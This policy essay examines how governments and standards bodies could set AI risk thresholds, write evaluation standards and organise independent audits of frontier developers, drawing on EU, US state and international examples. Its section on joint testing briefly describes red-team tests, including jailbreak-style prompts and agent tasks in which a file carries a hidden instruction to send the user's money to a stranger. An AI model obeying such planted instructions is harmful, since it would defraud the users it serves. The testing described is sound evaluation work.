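Deciding how much risk from a model is tolerable is the choice that most plainly belongs to government, but so far no level of government has made it, and it is left mostly to developers. Paskov and colleagues describe how Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI wrote frameworks in which results on their own evaluations trigger safeguards, and how sixteen companies promised in 2024 to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. The AI Act and the American state acts contain numerical thresholds for computing power, but none for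 how much a model may help a would-be attacker.

### Who writes standards, and with what legal force

The most international standards come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), whose members are national standards bodies. These standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. The best-known one on AI, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how an organisation manages its AI work but does not explain how to measure uplift.

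In Europe, similar committees have more legal weight. The European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies, to write "harmonised standards" for the AI Act. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission checks each text against the law and, if the standard passes, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Regulators then presume that a high-risk AI system that follows the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity"). A company may comply another way, but it must then show that its system meets those requirements.

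The first such standard, EN 18286, took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It applies to companies that provide high-risk systems, such as hiring software. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a framework for governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle. The standard deals with how a company is managed more than with how its systems are tested.

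A different text, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, covers the models that might need an uplift test. Independent experts drafted it for the Commission, and developers choose whether to sign. Its legal force is weaker. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, states that such codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity", although developers can rely on a code that has passed an official assessment of its adequacy. The Code requires test methods to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, three of the four qualities that Paskov and colleagues had proposed. It omits the fourth, portability, which a single test needs if it is to serve many markets.

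The Code is also unusual in mentioning uplift studies. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined 136 provisions on evaluation and found human uplift testing in only two documents, the Code and a 2024 publication from the UK AI Security Institute. Ninety of the provisions involve developers assessing themselves and thirty allow an independent third party to do the assessment; some do both.

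The American standards agency NIST cannot require developers to follow its testing guidance. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) drafted a guide to automated benchmark tests, NIST AI 800-2, and took comments on it until 31 March 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents the aim as voluntary adoption. Still, by July a group of ten institutes had based their first joint guidance on the draft.

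The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science began in November 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The network's joint guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), is intended for third-party evaluators and is not binding.

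Some of its advice clarifies what a common test would involve. Evaluators should always score answers by the same criteria, but they may need to prompt different models differently, because a poorly suited prompt reveals little about what a model can do. They should also keep questions or answers private where possible, since a model trained on them may get a score that overstates its ability.

The guidance covers tests in which software grades the answers. It excludes tests of safeguards, tests of AI agents (systems that use tools to carry out tasks), human uplift studies and the interpretation of results. It therefore covers none of the hard steps in the biological example.

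This fits a common objection to international standards, that a text everyone must accept will contain only what everyone already does. The network's earlier list of agreed points also supports this objection. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports agreement that evaluations need clear objectives and that headline findings should be easy to understand. Members had not settled whether evaluators should start from a theory of how a capability leads to harm, or how much they should disclose. But even an uncontroversial agreement on what to report makes two countries' results easier to compare. The network's members chose automated tests first because new evaluators will probably start there, and they plan to turn to agents next.

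### The network's joint tests

The network's joint exercises are better evidence than its documents of whether institutes from different countries can test a model together. The network published the results of its third exercise in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

In the second exercise, the institutes tested whether a model's safeguards work as well in other languages as in English (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). They translated more than 6,000 prompts and put them to two openly available models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to trick the model into breaking its rules. A third model evaluated the answers, and people working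 for each institute checked the evaluations in languages they knew.

Safeguards in other languages were slightly weaker than in English, generally within 10 to 15 percent. Protection against trickery was the weakest safeguard in every language. The results mostly come from a single run with few human checkers, so small differences between languages mean little.

Literal translation was not good enough, because a prompt full of English names doesn't properly test how a model handles a Japanese conversation. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, the models tended to refuse indirectly, which Vij and colleagues attribute to politeness. A scoring rule that recognises only a flat "no" would miss many of these refusals. Even a test method meant to be the same everywhere therefore needs local knowledge that a central drafting committee may not have.

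The third exercise tested agents. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK one on cybersecurity. The American institute did not take part. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the Singaporean strand two agents each attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools. Some tasks were openly malicious. Others were innocent but contained a trap, such as a file with a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. Human annotators decided whether the agent had behaved safely, and two other models judged the same behaviour.

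| | Average pass rate | Range across languages |
|---|---|---|
| Larger agent, closed weights | about 46% | about 33% to 57% |
| Smaller agent, open weights | about 23% | about 14% to 35% |

A pass rate of 46 percent on 156 tasks has a sampling error of about 8 points either way. The judging was a bigger source of uncertainty. One judge model disagreed with the human annotators on 15 to 36 percent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41 percent. The models were usually more lenient. For example, when some agents began a malicious task and then paused to ask a question, the annotators failed them for starting, but some judge models passed them because they hadn't finished. If a law set the pass mark at 50 percent, whether the agent met it could depend on the choice of judge.

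People also disagreed with each other, for example about whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. The answer determines whether the same behaviour passes or fails. Countries with different views of medical privacy could reasonably answer differently, so the scoring rule contains a small, implicit political choice. Seah and colleagues recommend agreeing on such cases before the test begins. An international method could instead label and report them separately, so that each country could apply its own answer.

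The exercises show that institutes can share translation, testing and marking across borders. But they were meant to improve methods, and no government had to act on the results. Neither the language exercise nor the agent exercise measured biological uplift.

### How late standards helped postpone Europe's high-risk rules

Slowness is the objection with the clearest evidence. CEN and CENELEC missed their autumn 2025 deadline for finishing their AI Act standards and then aimed for the end of 2026, according to IAPP's *European Commission misses deadline for AI Act guidance on high-risk systems* (2026).

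In a newsletter about the delay, Adam Leon Smith cites the complexity of the work and the standards bodies' limited resources. Parts of the AI Act also had no counterpart in existing standards work. The committee in charge, JTC 21, was one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory, and it had to reach consensus.

The delay mattered even though the AI Act does not oblige anybody to use harmonised standards. A company without a standard to follow has to work out for itself what the law's general wording requires, and hope that the regulator agrees. Chamber of Progress, an American technology industry group, argued that companies deserved the same extra time the policymakers had given themselves.

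The legislators largely accepted this. The July 2026 regulation postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and law enforcement from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. According to the regulation's preamble, the causes were late standards and guidance, and member states that were late in setting up their national authorities. CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July, four days after the date of the regulation. Other standards were still drafts that month, including the one on how AI systems should keep logs.

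The standards bodies tried to speed up their work. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) set out an exceptional procedure under which a draft that does well in public consultation can skip the final vote, with the comments held over for the next version. A smaller group would also finish the most delayed drafts. According to the law firm CMS, several members of the technical committee warned that this could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. Speed does conflict with consensus here, and consensus is much of what makes a private committee's text acceptable as a route to legal compliance.

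Committee membership is also a concern, because drafting takes years of unpaid meetings, which large companies can afford more easily than charities. The European Ombudsman has handled a complaint from campaigners who had questioned the Commission about transparency at CEN and CENELEC and the mix of experts on JTC 21. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that the consumer organisation ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. This shows that consumers had a seat, but it doesn't rebut the charge that industry had far more. Such an imbalance does less damage when a committee decides how to measure something than when it decides how much harm is acceptable, which is another reason to keep pass marks out of technical standards.

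The postponement did not affect the separate duties for general-purpose models. For these models, the Code of Practice serves the purpose that harmonised standards were meant to serve for high-risk systems. The Code was published in July 2025, less than a year after the AI Act entered into force. It was quicker to produce than the standards partly because it gives companies less legal protection.

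### Proposals for a standing standards body

Manheim and colleagues think faster committees would not be enough. They argue that fixed auditing standards can do harm, because inconsistent standards multiply and then go out of date. Their example is ChatGPT, which changed its underlying model and became able to handle images within about a year. A safety audit standard written for the 2022 version would have been badly inadequate by the end of 2023. A model can also become more dangerous without changing, if somebody builds new software around it or if biological design tools improve.

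Manheim and colleagues want an AI Audit Standards Board with a permanent mandate to revise auditing methods, and compare it to the bodies that set accounting standards. Audits under its rules would examine how a company collects data, trains models and treats safety concerns, as well as the finished model. They don't tie the idea firmly to one level of government, but they warn that differing national standards in the pharmaceutical industry duplicated work and hurt poorer countries most, which favours setting standards at a high level.

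Paskov and colleagues would set evaluation standards at the EU level because, in 2024, the EU was the only jurisdiction that could compel developers to evaluate general-purpose models. They propose a taskforce of vetted independent researchers that would update the standards about once a year, or sooner after a qualified warning. The taskforce could sit within the AI Act's Scientific Panel, whose members must be independent of AI companies, or its Advisory Forum, which admits industry experts and has a direct link to the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. The Panel looks like the better choice if the main worry is industry influence, since a taskforce there could still ask companies for advice.

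The taskforce would have three sets of duties, which is a lot for one body. It would keep a list of systemic risks and define experiments that demonstrate them; write standards for running evaluations; and control quality by setting rules for evaluators' conduct, vetting evaluators and checking their results. Defining an experiment that would "demonstrate the presence of the risk" comes close to setting a threshold. Researchers who write a method may also be slow to find fault with it when they check the results.

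Paskov and colleagues also list ways the plan could fail. Salaries might not match those in industry, and procedures might be too slow to keep up with the technology. Extra paperwork could deter new evaluators when there are already too few, and a standard could persuade people that the risk is under control. This last danger is hard to guard against because it is difficult to measure whether a standard has improved safety. In its *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, prefers to let evaluation science and best practice advance alongside longer-term standards. Developers have an obvious interest in staying flexible, but the experience of JTC 21 gives some support to this approach.

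Rules for auditors' conduct may not need to be set at a high level of government. The survey of twenty middle powers found its most explicit system for certifying third parties in the Dubai International Financial Centre, a business district with its own laws. The data protection commissioner there could already accredit certification bodies and extended that power to AI in 2026.

### Which tests governments should develop themselves

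A standards body can specify what makes a good test, but someone still has to build it. Thurnherr and colleagues compare four arrangements. A government institute can build the tests itself, which protects secrets and keeps the work independent of companies but is expensive. It can work jointly with contractors, who bring rare skills and can sometimes see classified material, but this takes more coordination. It can fund third parties to work independently, which encourages experiments but weakens quality control. Finally, the AI companies can build the tests, since they know their models best, but they also gain the most from an easy test.

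To choose between these, Thurnherr and colleagues ask who has the skills, the money, the security clearance and the access to the model, and then which of those candidates is fast and independent enough. They apply this to three tests:

| Test | What matters most | Who should develop it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a model gives detailed instructions for advanced bioweapons | May need classified information and deep access to the model | Government institutes, in-house |
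| Whether a model helps by explaining public information, measured in an uplift study | Needs rare biological expertise, but no secrets or special access | Several funded third parties, and possibly companies under a legal duty |
| Whether a model helps with cyberattacks, tested only through its normal inputs and outputs | Expertise exists inside and outside government, and most of the information is unclassified | Several funded third parties, and possibly companies under a legal duty |

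The uplift study is therefore assigned mainly to outsiders, even though the potential harm is enormous. Where companies develop tests, Thurnherr and colleagues want them to be verifiable, so that a public body could detect any that don't work. Third parties that depend on repeat business from the companies whose models they test also have a conflict of interest, though a milder one. Governments could reduce this conflict by negotiating contracts and model access for them.

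These recommendations divide the work by type of organisation, but they also affect which levels of government can do it. Only a government with cleared specialists can build the classified bioweapons test, which rules out nearly all states and cities and many countries. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that institutes in countries with leading developers could develop and run the most critical tests on behalf of other institutes.

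Secrecy complicates that arrangement. A country that relies on another's result will want to know how it was obtained, but publishing the questions could help attackers or let developers train their models on the answers. The network's members have moved towards what the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) calls "selective disclosure". Evaluators explain a test's purpose and method but withhold dangerous biological or cyber datasets and successful ways of breaking a model's safeguards. For the uplift study, this could mean publishing the group sizes, scoring rules and confidence interval while keeping the laboratory task secret. Foreign officials could then check the statistics and set their own threshold, but without security-cleared biologists of their own, they would still have to trust that the task was a good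 stand-in for the real one.

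## Running audits

Once a test method exists, somebody has to use it on a real company and decide what the results mean. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, divide this work into three steps: developing the audit, collecting evidence and judging the evidence. An audit can also have three different objects, namely the company's governance, its security and the model itself. Suppose a developer claims that its new model can't help an amateur make a virus, and that nobody can steal a copy with the safeguards removed. A full audit of that claim might look like this:

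| Object | Develop | Collect evidence | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | List the approvals a risky release needs | Read the minutes, interview staff | Did the company follow its own procedure? |
| Security | Choose which kinds of thief to plan for | Inspect the premises, try to break in | Could such a thief copy the model? |
| Model | Choose the tasks and the number of attempts | Run the tests | Do the results support the claim? |

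Audits of the model differ most in how much the auditor can see. In a black-box audit, the auditor types in questions and reads the answers, as a customer would. In a white-box audit, the auditor also examines the model's internal workings. Grey-box audits fall in between. A black-box test can show that the model refuses to help with the virus, but it may not reveal what the model could do for someone who got around the refusal.

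*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* surveys twenty middle powers, which are jurisdictions (including the EU) that host no frontier developer. Of the 136 provisions in the survey, 90 accept self-assessment by the company. Only six of the 136 are in binding law, and only two of those, one in the EU and one in South Korea, impose a duty on the company that built the model. A company can meet the EU duty without involving a third party.

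### When governments do the auditing

Stein and colleagues asked when a government should audit AI companies itself and when it should leave audits to private firms. They compared nine existing regimes, eight American and one European. The American ones certify aircraft, authorise radio devices, approve medical software, check companies' annual reports, rate financial securities, and examine cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. The European one audits large online platforms.

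They scored each industry on seven factors, using a rough measure for each:

| Factor | Measure |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the risk | Length of international standards, and the share still being written |
| Possible harm to outsiders | Ratings in a national risk register |
| Public attention | Number of Google News results over five years |
| Market concentration | Herfindahl index (the sum of squared market shares) |
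| Cost of checking claims | How invasive the test procedure is |
| Sensitivity of the information | Government secrecy classifications |
| Rarity of the skills | Auditors' salaries |

Each factor was scored 1 (low), 2 (medium) or 3 (high). Nuclear cybersecurity had the highest average, at about 2.7, followed by aviation at 2.4. Accounting and radio devices had the lowest, at 1.4. Public bodies do more of the auditing where the scores are higher. In aviation they are heavily involved in all three steps, while for radio devices private auditors collect and assess the evidence and the government assesses the auditors.

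For advanced AI, the average came out anywhere between 1.7 and 2.9. That range starts just above accounting and ends above nuclear power, so the scores can't tell a government how to treat AI until it has decided how dangerous AI is. Some of the inputs are also assumptions. For market concentration, Stein and colleagues imagined two firms with a quarter of the market each and four with an eighth each, which gives an index of

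2 × 25² + 4 × 12.5² = 1,875,

somewhat above their figure of 1,500 for nuclear power.

From the nine cases they derived a three-step logic for assigning an audit:

1. Criticality. If the possible harm is severe or poorly understood, checking is expensive, or the information is sensitive, the auditor should be a public body or someone a public body appoints. An auditor chosen by the company is acceptable only for well-understood risks with standardised tests.
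2. Efficiency. Ask who has the staff, skills and access, or could build them quickly. A large volume of routine audits favours private firms.
3. Suitable auditors. Match the audit to whoever has the qualities that the other two steps showed to be most important.

This approach would split the audit of the virus claim between public bodies and private auditors. Public bodies would take part directly in the grey-box and white-box tests for weapons risk, because a leaked result could help an attacker. Private auditors under public oversight could check governance, most of the security and the simpler black-box benchmarks, since auditors in other industries already do similar work.

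Stein and colleagues estimated how many people public testing of AI would need. They counted the public staff who work on audits in each American regime and scaled the numbers to an AI industry with annual revenue of $25 billion, their figure for the United States in 2024.

| Regime | Public audit staff | Scaled to the AI industry |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 |
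| Nuclear cybersecurity | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Power-grid cybersecurity | under 30 | 250–400 |
| Accounting, securities, radio devices | 30 or fewer each | under 30 each |

The paper concludes that a jurisdiction the size of the United States would need hundreds of public auditors if AI stays risky and concentrated, with up to a dozen working on a single threat. It calls this estimate a first approximation, and revenue is a poor guide to the number of audits. The accounting figure also seems to leave out the national board, which inspects company auditors and employed more than 800 people in 2024. Overseeing private auditors may therefore require many more staff than the table suggests.

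More importantly, Stein and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure whether any of the nine regimes works. They assume that a regime is effective when the type of auditor suits the type of risk. In aviation, for example, the US regulator lets aircraft manufacturers' own employees do much of the certification work on its behalf, and it had approved the Boeing 737 Max before two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. A country that adopted the American division of labour would take on the same weakness.

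### Private auditors and levels of assurance

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose relying mainly on private auditors, some for-profit and some non-profit. They don't trust companies to check their own work, and they doubt that governments alone would have the expertise, staff and speed to do it. Public authorities would oversee the market through an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation and would need government approval for its standards.

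Stein and colleagues would also use private firms for much of this work, so the disagreement is about who should run the most dangerous model tests. The UK AI Security Institute is some evidence that a government can run these tests, but it has no statutory mandate and tests the models that companies choose to submit. So governments may lack legal access to models more than they lack talent, and hiring private auditors wouldn't solve the access problem.

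Brundage and colleagues' most useful contribution is a scale for how much confidence an audit deserves. It has four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs:

- AAL-1 is the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can mostly speak about one particular system.
- AAL-2 gives the auditor more non-public information, depends less on the company's statements, and looks at risks across the whole company.
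- AAL-3 takes still less for granted. Nobody can yet carry out such an audit.
- AAL-4 would let the auditor rule out significant deception by the company. This isn't yet possible either.

They recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In the virus example, an AAL-1 auditor might test the released model and read the company's account of its security. An AAL-2 auditor might also interview the security staff and check whether the company runs a less restricted version internally. If the company hid that version well enough, both auditors could miss it.

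A government that requires "an independent audit" without naming a level could therefore get very different audits from different auditors. It might also accept an AAL-1 report as proof of something that only an AAL-4 audit could establish. The scale doesn't specify how long an audit stays valid, but Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically when those conditions change.

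### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The best experiment on auditor independence took place in the Indian state of Gujarat, which requires polluting factories to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each factory traditionally chose and paid its own auditor. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test an alternative, and published the results in 2013.

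Researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to a new auditing system for two years. They assigned auditors to these plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Technical staff revisited some plants to repeat the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. The other 240 plants kept the existing system.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants broke the limit for particulates, but repeat measurements put the true share at 59 percent. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit. Auditors in the new system were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants they audited then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. Some auditors worked under both systems and reported more honestly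 under the new one, so better auditors alone can't explain the difference.

AI auditors face the same incentive problem because they also depend on repeat business. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury et al., 2026) gives a second example. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities, so a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could try another.

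The remedy is harder to copy. The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from random assignment alone. A second smokestack reading is quick to take and can clearly contradict the first, but two honest auditors could disagree for weeks about whether a developer's safety procedure is adequate. Random assignment also requires interchangeable auditors, which AI doesn't have. Finally, the dirtiest plants cut their pollution because they expected the regulator to act on a very bad reading, so the remedy also depends on enforcement.

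Random re-checks are less likely to reach a dishonest auditor who has few clients. If an overseer repeats a random fifth of all audits, an auditor who skews the results for five clients has a 67 percent chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of having at least one of those audits repeated, compared with 20 percent for an auditor with a single client. But when only a handful of developers need a full audit each year, the overseer can re-check part of every audit, which Gujarat's regulator could not easily do with hundreds of plants.

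### The Illinois and California laws

Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, and California has started to regulate the auditors. The law firm Hunton (2026) reports that skipping an Illinois audit can cost a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and that only the attorney general can bring a case.

The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a text from before final passage, sets out how these audits would work. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the audit fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must have experience working with people who understand frontier-model safety, and must get access to all reasonably necessary material, including unredacted documents. The developer may require the auditor to read the material on the developer's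 premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

These protections are sensible, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. The rule against result-based fees doesn't stop the auditor from hoping to be hired again. The engrossed text also gives state officials a redacted report, which makes it harder for them to notice a lenient audit.

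The auditor checks whether the developer substantially complied with the act, which mostly means whether it wrote a safety framework, followed it and published the required documents. If the developer committed to little in its framework, it could pass an accurate audit even though its model was dangerous. However, the auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail and may recommend improvements to how it ensures compliance, so the audit could at least reveal a weak safety process.

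California's governor signed two bills on auditors on September 9, 2026. One of them, SB 813, creates a state credential for "independent verification organizations", meaning auditors the state has found to be expert in assessing AI risks. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028 to write the application requirements, the criteria, and the procedures for suspending or removing an organisation. The agency must consider an applicant's technical staff, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies it assesses. Companies may pay these organisations at market rates, but payment can't depend on the result.

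SB 813 doesn't require developers to hire an auditor. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place is relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case.

The other bill, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. CIO Dive says it includes standards for independence, transparency and integrity, and Kalkar and colleagues report that auditors must register by 2029. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), which analyzes an earlier version of the bill, gives the agency's estimate that the register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year.

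The two states' laws could fit together quite well. Illinois requires a competent auditor but, as Kalkar and colleagues note, doesn't specify who decides which auditors qualify. California will make that decision for its own designations, although it doesn't require an audit. A developer could hire a California-designated organisation for its Illinois audit and cite the designation as evidence of competence, though Illinois wouldn't have to accept it.

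### Competing private overseers

California's credential resembles part of a larger proposal in Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, a non-profit that has promoted independent verification organisations. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark had earlier proposed "regulatory markets", in which governments would license private regulators and require companies to buy their services. Under Ball's proposal, companies could choose whether to join and would receive legal protection if they did.

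Under his scheme, a legislature sets up a commission, which licenses several private bodies. Each body publishes safety and security standards, certifies developers that meet them, and audits those developers once a year. A certified developer can't be sued for harm that its customers cause by misusing the model, unless the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The private body can withdraw a developer's certificate, and the commission can withdraw the body's licence.

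Ball supports the legal protection because he expects AI to become a basic technology like electricity or the telephone. Victims of telephone fraud can't sue the phone company, and he thinks courts would handle the misuse of AI badly, with judges and juries setting safety standards one accident at a time. He wants several private bodies so that they can try different methods and keep each other's costs down. They could also work across state lines, which would let a state adopt the scheme without adding to the patchwork of rules, though he would prefer a federal law.

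Developers could choose the most lenient body. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against this, such as letting the commission remove a body that ignores violations. But the commission can use that power only if it can recognise a poor audit, and one reason for using private bodies is that government is short of that expertise. The credit rating agencies of 2008 also had official designation, and banks still shopped around for favourable ratings.

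California adopted the licensing without the protection from lawsuits. Connecticut came slightly closer to Ball's proposal. Its pilot programme, which Kalkar and colleagues describe, allows up to five approved organisations to assess AI systems, and companies they verify can use that verification as some evidence in their favour in civil cases. Neither programme has yet produced results showing whether companies join or how strict the auditors are.

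Kalkar and colleagues support independent verification but would not let companies choose their own auditors. Developers would pay compulsory fees into a fund, and a separately governed administrator would choose and pay the auditor for each audit. A different body would decide which auditors qualify and inspect their work. This resembles the arrangement in Gujarat, but it would need a law compelling payment, so a voluntary scheme like Ball's could not easily adopt it.

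They also insist that the body that designates auditors should not run evaluations itself, because that would create a conflict of interest. Stein and colleagues, by contrast, want AI safety institutes both to carry out critical tests and to review other auditors' work. An institute will struggle to judge tests if it never runs any, but running them may lead it to favour auditors who use its methods. A government could put testing and auditor review in separate agencies, and lend testers to the agency that reviews auditors.

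Licensing will not produce experienced auditors quickly. Kalkar and colleagues point out that the current pool is small and overlaps with the staff of AI companies, and that the two groups share social circles and often the same views about which risks matter. They would therefore start by designating organisations for particular kinds of work, based on expertise and quality controls that officials can verify now, and add requirements as the science improves.

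A licence also doesn't give an auditor computers or access to a model. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined twelve African evaluation projects and distinguished control over a test's design from control over the computing, data, money and model access it needs. Only two projects reached "high" independence, and in both, African teams held both kinds of control. Where African teams designed the work but others controlled the resources, independence was partial at most. This finding follows partly from the definitions, as Adan and colleagues acknowledge, because they count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence. It still matters for Ball's scheme and California's, because a licensed auditor has only limited independence if it relies on the developer's free credits and servers and can work only as long as the developer allows.

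### Which government should license auditors

Oversight of AI auditors could be divided as it is in American accounting. States license individual accountants, while a national board, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), oversees the firms that audit companies listed on the stock market. The profession largely policed itself until 2002, when Congress created the board after the energy company Enron collapsed and it emerged that its auditor had approved misleading accounts.

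The PCAOB is a private non-profit body with public powers. It registers audit firms, writes the standards they must follow, inspects samples of their work, and can fine or bar them. It inspects the largest firms every year and most others at least once every three years. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, appoints the board's members and approves its rules and budget. Listed companies and brokers fund the board through a compulsory fee.

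Kalkar and colleagues cite this fee as a precedent for their pooled fund, but it covers only half of what they want, because it pays for the overseer while each company still chooses and pays its own auditor. The PCAOB has the repeat measurements of the Gujarat experiment, but not its random assignment or central pay. PCAOB inspectors found that firms had approved the accounts without enough evidence in 46 percent of the audits they reviewed in 2023. The board partly targets risky audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Even so, these were registered firms in an old profession with detailed standards, and newly licensed AI auditors are unlikely to do better without anyone checking them.

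The same two-level arrangement would suit AI. Auditors who check hiring software or school chatbots are numerous and need to know local law and users, so a state register makes sense for them. Auditors of frontier developers will be few, and each state that vetted them would examine the same firms. If twenty states ran registers at the cost estimated for California's, the total would be $100 million to $200 million a year, although that would also cover registering ordinary AI auditors.

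The US federal government and the Commission's AI Office in the EU are therefore better placed to license frontier auditors. The AI Office can also act on what it finds. In the survey of middle powers, ten other jurisdictions have an evaluation body, but none of those bodies can do this. There are already American proposals for national licensing. Kalkar and colleagues list a discussion draft from June 2026 that would have the federal testing centre CAISI license the auditors, and a bill introduced in July that would give the job to the Commerce Department. Both would require audits twice a year. Whether such a law could also displace the state audit laws is a separate dispute.

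Until Congress acts, state licensing is better than none. California can identify unqualified auditors, and a national licensing body could later adopt its criteria. The main risk is that another state offers an easier licence to attract auditors. A national minimum standard would prevent this.

### Access and security clearance

The law that orders an audit has to give the auditor the right to see the evidence. A state can require a company to open its files to a private auditor, as Illinois does. But an auditor needs a federal clearance to see classified evidence, such as any weapons information used in the virus test, and no state can grant one. In the EU, member states' security authorities vet people for clearance, so even an EU-led audit would depend on national governments to vet its auditors.

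Most of an audit doesn't need cleared staff. Auditors can read board minutes and check whether the company followed its release procedure under a confidentiality agreement, perhaps in a locked reading room. Stein and colleagues would require clearance for grey-box and white-box audits of highly capable models. That is a good reason to have a small cleared team do those audits and a larger private team do the rest. The private team could then report whether the company ran its process properly, and the cleared team could report whether the dangerous tests came out as the company claimed.

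Access can also compromise auditors' independence. Kalkar and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to embed independent evaluators with privileges like those of employees. Evaluators should learn much more this way than from a few days with a black-box model. But the companies control the terms, and disputes about what the evaluators may publish have already begun. Kalkar and colleagues propose sending access disputes to binding arbitration. They would also let auditors report that the evidence was insufficient, so that a company can't improve its result by withholding documents.

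Organisations that only use a model have the opposite problem, because somebody else holds the information. When Michigan's auditor general examined the state's unemployment agency, the agency could not supply complete and timely data about its algorithmic system, because it depended on the outside company that had built the system. A state or city that wants to audit its own use of AI therefore needs the developer to be obliged to cooperate. If no law requires this, the state or city can write it into the purchase contract.

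### One audit for several jurisdictions

A frontier developer may soon have to give similar evidence to several American states, the EU and others. Mutual recognition would reduce this repetition, and the state laws contain early versions of it. SB 813 directs California's agency to limit duplication where practicable, for example by accepting reports and audits prepared for substantially similar requirements, as long as they also meet California's. The engrossed Illinois text would let a developer comply through a federal regime instead, but only if that regime also requires independent audits at least about as strict as Illinois's.

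Foreign firms that audit companies listed in the United States must register with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) and accept its inspections. The board can rely partly on inspections by a firm's home regulator, depending on how independent and rigorous it considers that regulator. For years, China refused to let American inspectors see the audit files of firms in mainland China and Hong Kong. Congress responded in 2020 with a law that could remove Chinese companies from American stock exchanges, and the two governments reached an agreement on inspections in August 2022. Inspectors then found serious deficiencies in seven of the first eight audits they reviewed, at two large firms.

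The inspectors reviewed only eight audits and didn't choose them at random. But American investors had relied on these firms' work for years, and the problems came to light only after the United States gained the right to inspect it. Mutual recognition of AI audits should include the same right. The United States had to threaten to cut off access to its market to obtain that right, and only the United States, the EU, China and perhaps a few others could make a comparable threat to a frontier developer's home government.

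Governments can accept each other's audit evidence more readily than each other's verdicts. A finding that thieves could copy a model's weights is true in every country, even if countries set different thresholds, but a verdict on whether a company obeyed Illinois law matters mainly in Illinois. Kalkar and colleagues warn that a finding shouldn't transfer automatically to another jurisdiction, group of users or use of the system. The most promising arrangement is therefore a shared evidence file from which each government draws its own conclusion. The California, New York and Illinois acts are so similar that those states could probably share most of the conclusion as well.

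When governments share one audit, they also lose a second chance to catch a serious flaw. If two independent audits each have a 20 percent chance of missing the flaw, the chance that both miss it is only 4 percent. The benefit of a second audit is smaller in practice, because auditors who use the same methods and read the same company documents tend to miss the same flaws. A government that accepts a foreign audit could keep much of the benefit by repeating one or two of the most important tests itself.

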